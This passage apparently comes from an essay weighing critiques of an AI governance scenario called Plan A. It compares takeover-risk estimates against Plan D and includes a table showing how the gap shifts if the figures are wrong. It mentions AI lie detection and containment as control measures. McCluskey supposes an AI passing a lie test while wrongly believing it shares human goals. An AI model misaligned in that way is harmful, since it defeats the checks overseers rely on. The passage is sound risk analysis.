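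Greenblatt replies that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or badly executed attempts, because inspections and very open research would achieve a lot even if governments did the rest badly. He also thinks a poor version could develop into a better one. This is a good answer to the worry that governments would be clumsy, but it doesn't do much to answer Soares, who thinks the research itself would go wrong. If Soares is right, the 19% estimate is far too low.

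Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Both reactions can be correct, because a plan can be better than every alternative without having a good chance of working. The weakness of the other plans is therefore not a reason to lower the estimate of Plan A's takeover risk.

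### McCluskey's view of Plan A

McCluskey (2026), in *Plan A, by AI-2040*, largely endorses the plan and calls it much more realistic than most people think. He expects AI to help politicians make more thoughtful decisions on roughly the scenario's schedule, though only just in time. He also points out that an agreement to control nuclear weapons didn't look hopeless in the late 1940s, when he thinks the world was closer to a cold war than it is now. But an actual nuclear deal took a long time, which concerns him.

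His main doubts are about lie detection and the limit on the number of robots. He gives about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection, for both AIs and people, will arrive in time to play its role in the scenario. Even then, an AI could pass the test because it sincerely but wrongly believed that it shared human goals. He expects the robot limit to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead over the US, while the US would object to a limit based on how many robots each country had when it signed. He would leave this limit out of the main agreement for a year or two.

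Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed, the extra data centres would make a new race much faster. McCluskey is less worried about this. He thinks it may matter more how much people know about alignment when the race starts, and they should know more after several years of Plan A.

McCluskey gives no takeover probability, and his 70% shouldn't be read as one, because if lie detection fails, people could still slow down further or rely on keeping the AIs contained. He also suspects that alignment is modestly easier than the authors think, which would lower the risk under every plan.

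### What survives if the numbers are wrong

Because estimates of the level of risk differ so much, it helps to know which conclusions depend on it. The table shows how the gap between Greenblatt's figures for Plan D and Plan A changes if those figures are wrong in various ways.

| Change to Greenblatt's figures | Plan D | Plan A | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 19% | 26 | 58% |
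| Both halved | 22.5% | 9.5% | 13 | 58% |
| Both divided by ten | 4.5% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 58% |
| Only Plan D halved | 22.5% | 19% | 3.5 | 16% |
| Only Plan A doubled | 45% | 38% | 7 | 16% |

If both figures are twice as high as they should be, Plan A still removes 58% of the risk. But the absolute gain halves, from 26 points to 13, and so does the value of making Plan A more likely. A campaign that moved five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.65 points instead of 1.3, or by only 0.13 points if both figures are ten times too high. Someone who accepted the smallest figures could agree with Greenblatt that Plan A is safer and still think that its drawbacks outweigh that benefit.

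An error that affects only one plan distorts the comparison more than an error that affects both. Suppose Greenblatt's figure for Plan A is right. If the true risk under Plan D is half his estimate, most of Plan A's benefit disappears, and if it is below 19%, racing under Plan D is safer than the agreement in Plan A.

Lee's objection mostly shifts the estimates for all the plans in the same direction. If AI is less powerful than the authors expect, takeover is less likely under every plan, so their ranking by risk may well stay the same. Davidson's worry about data centres could change the ranking, because it raises the risk only under Plan A. At least part of Soares's objection could change it too. If AI-assisted research can't solve alignment, Plan A loses much of its advantage, whereas Plan D was already dangerous.

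Greenblatt's own revision also changed only one estimate. He raised his risk estimate for Plan A by 12 points, to 19%, and left Plan D at 45%. Another 12-point rise would bring Plan A to 31% and shrink the gap between the two plans from 26 points to 14. Halving both current estimates would shrink it to 13.
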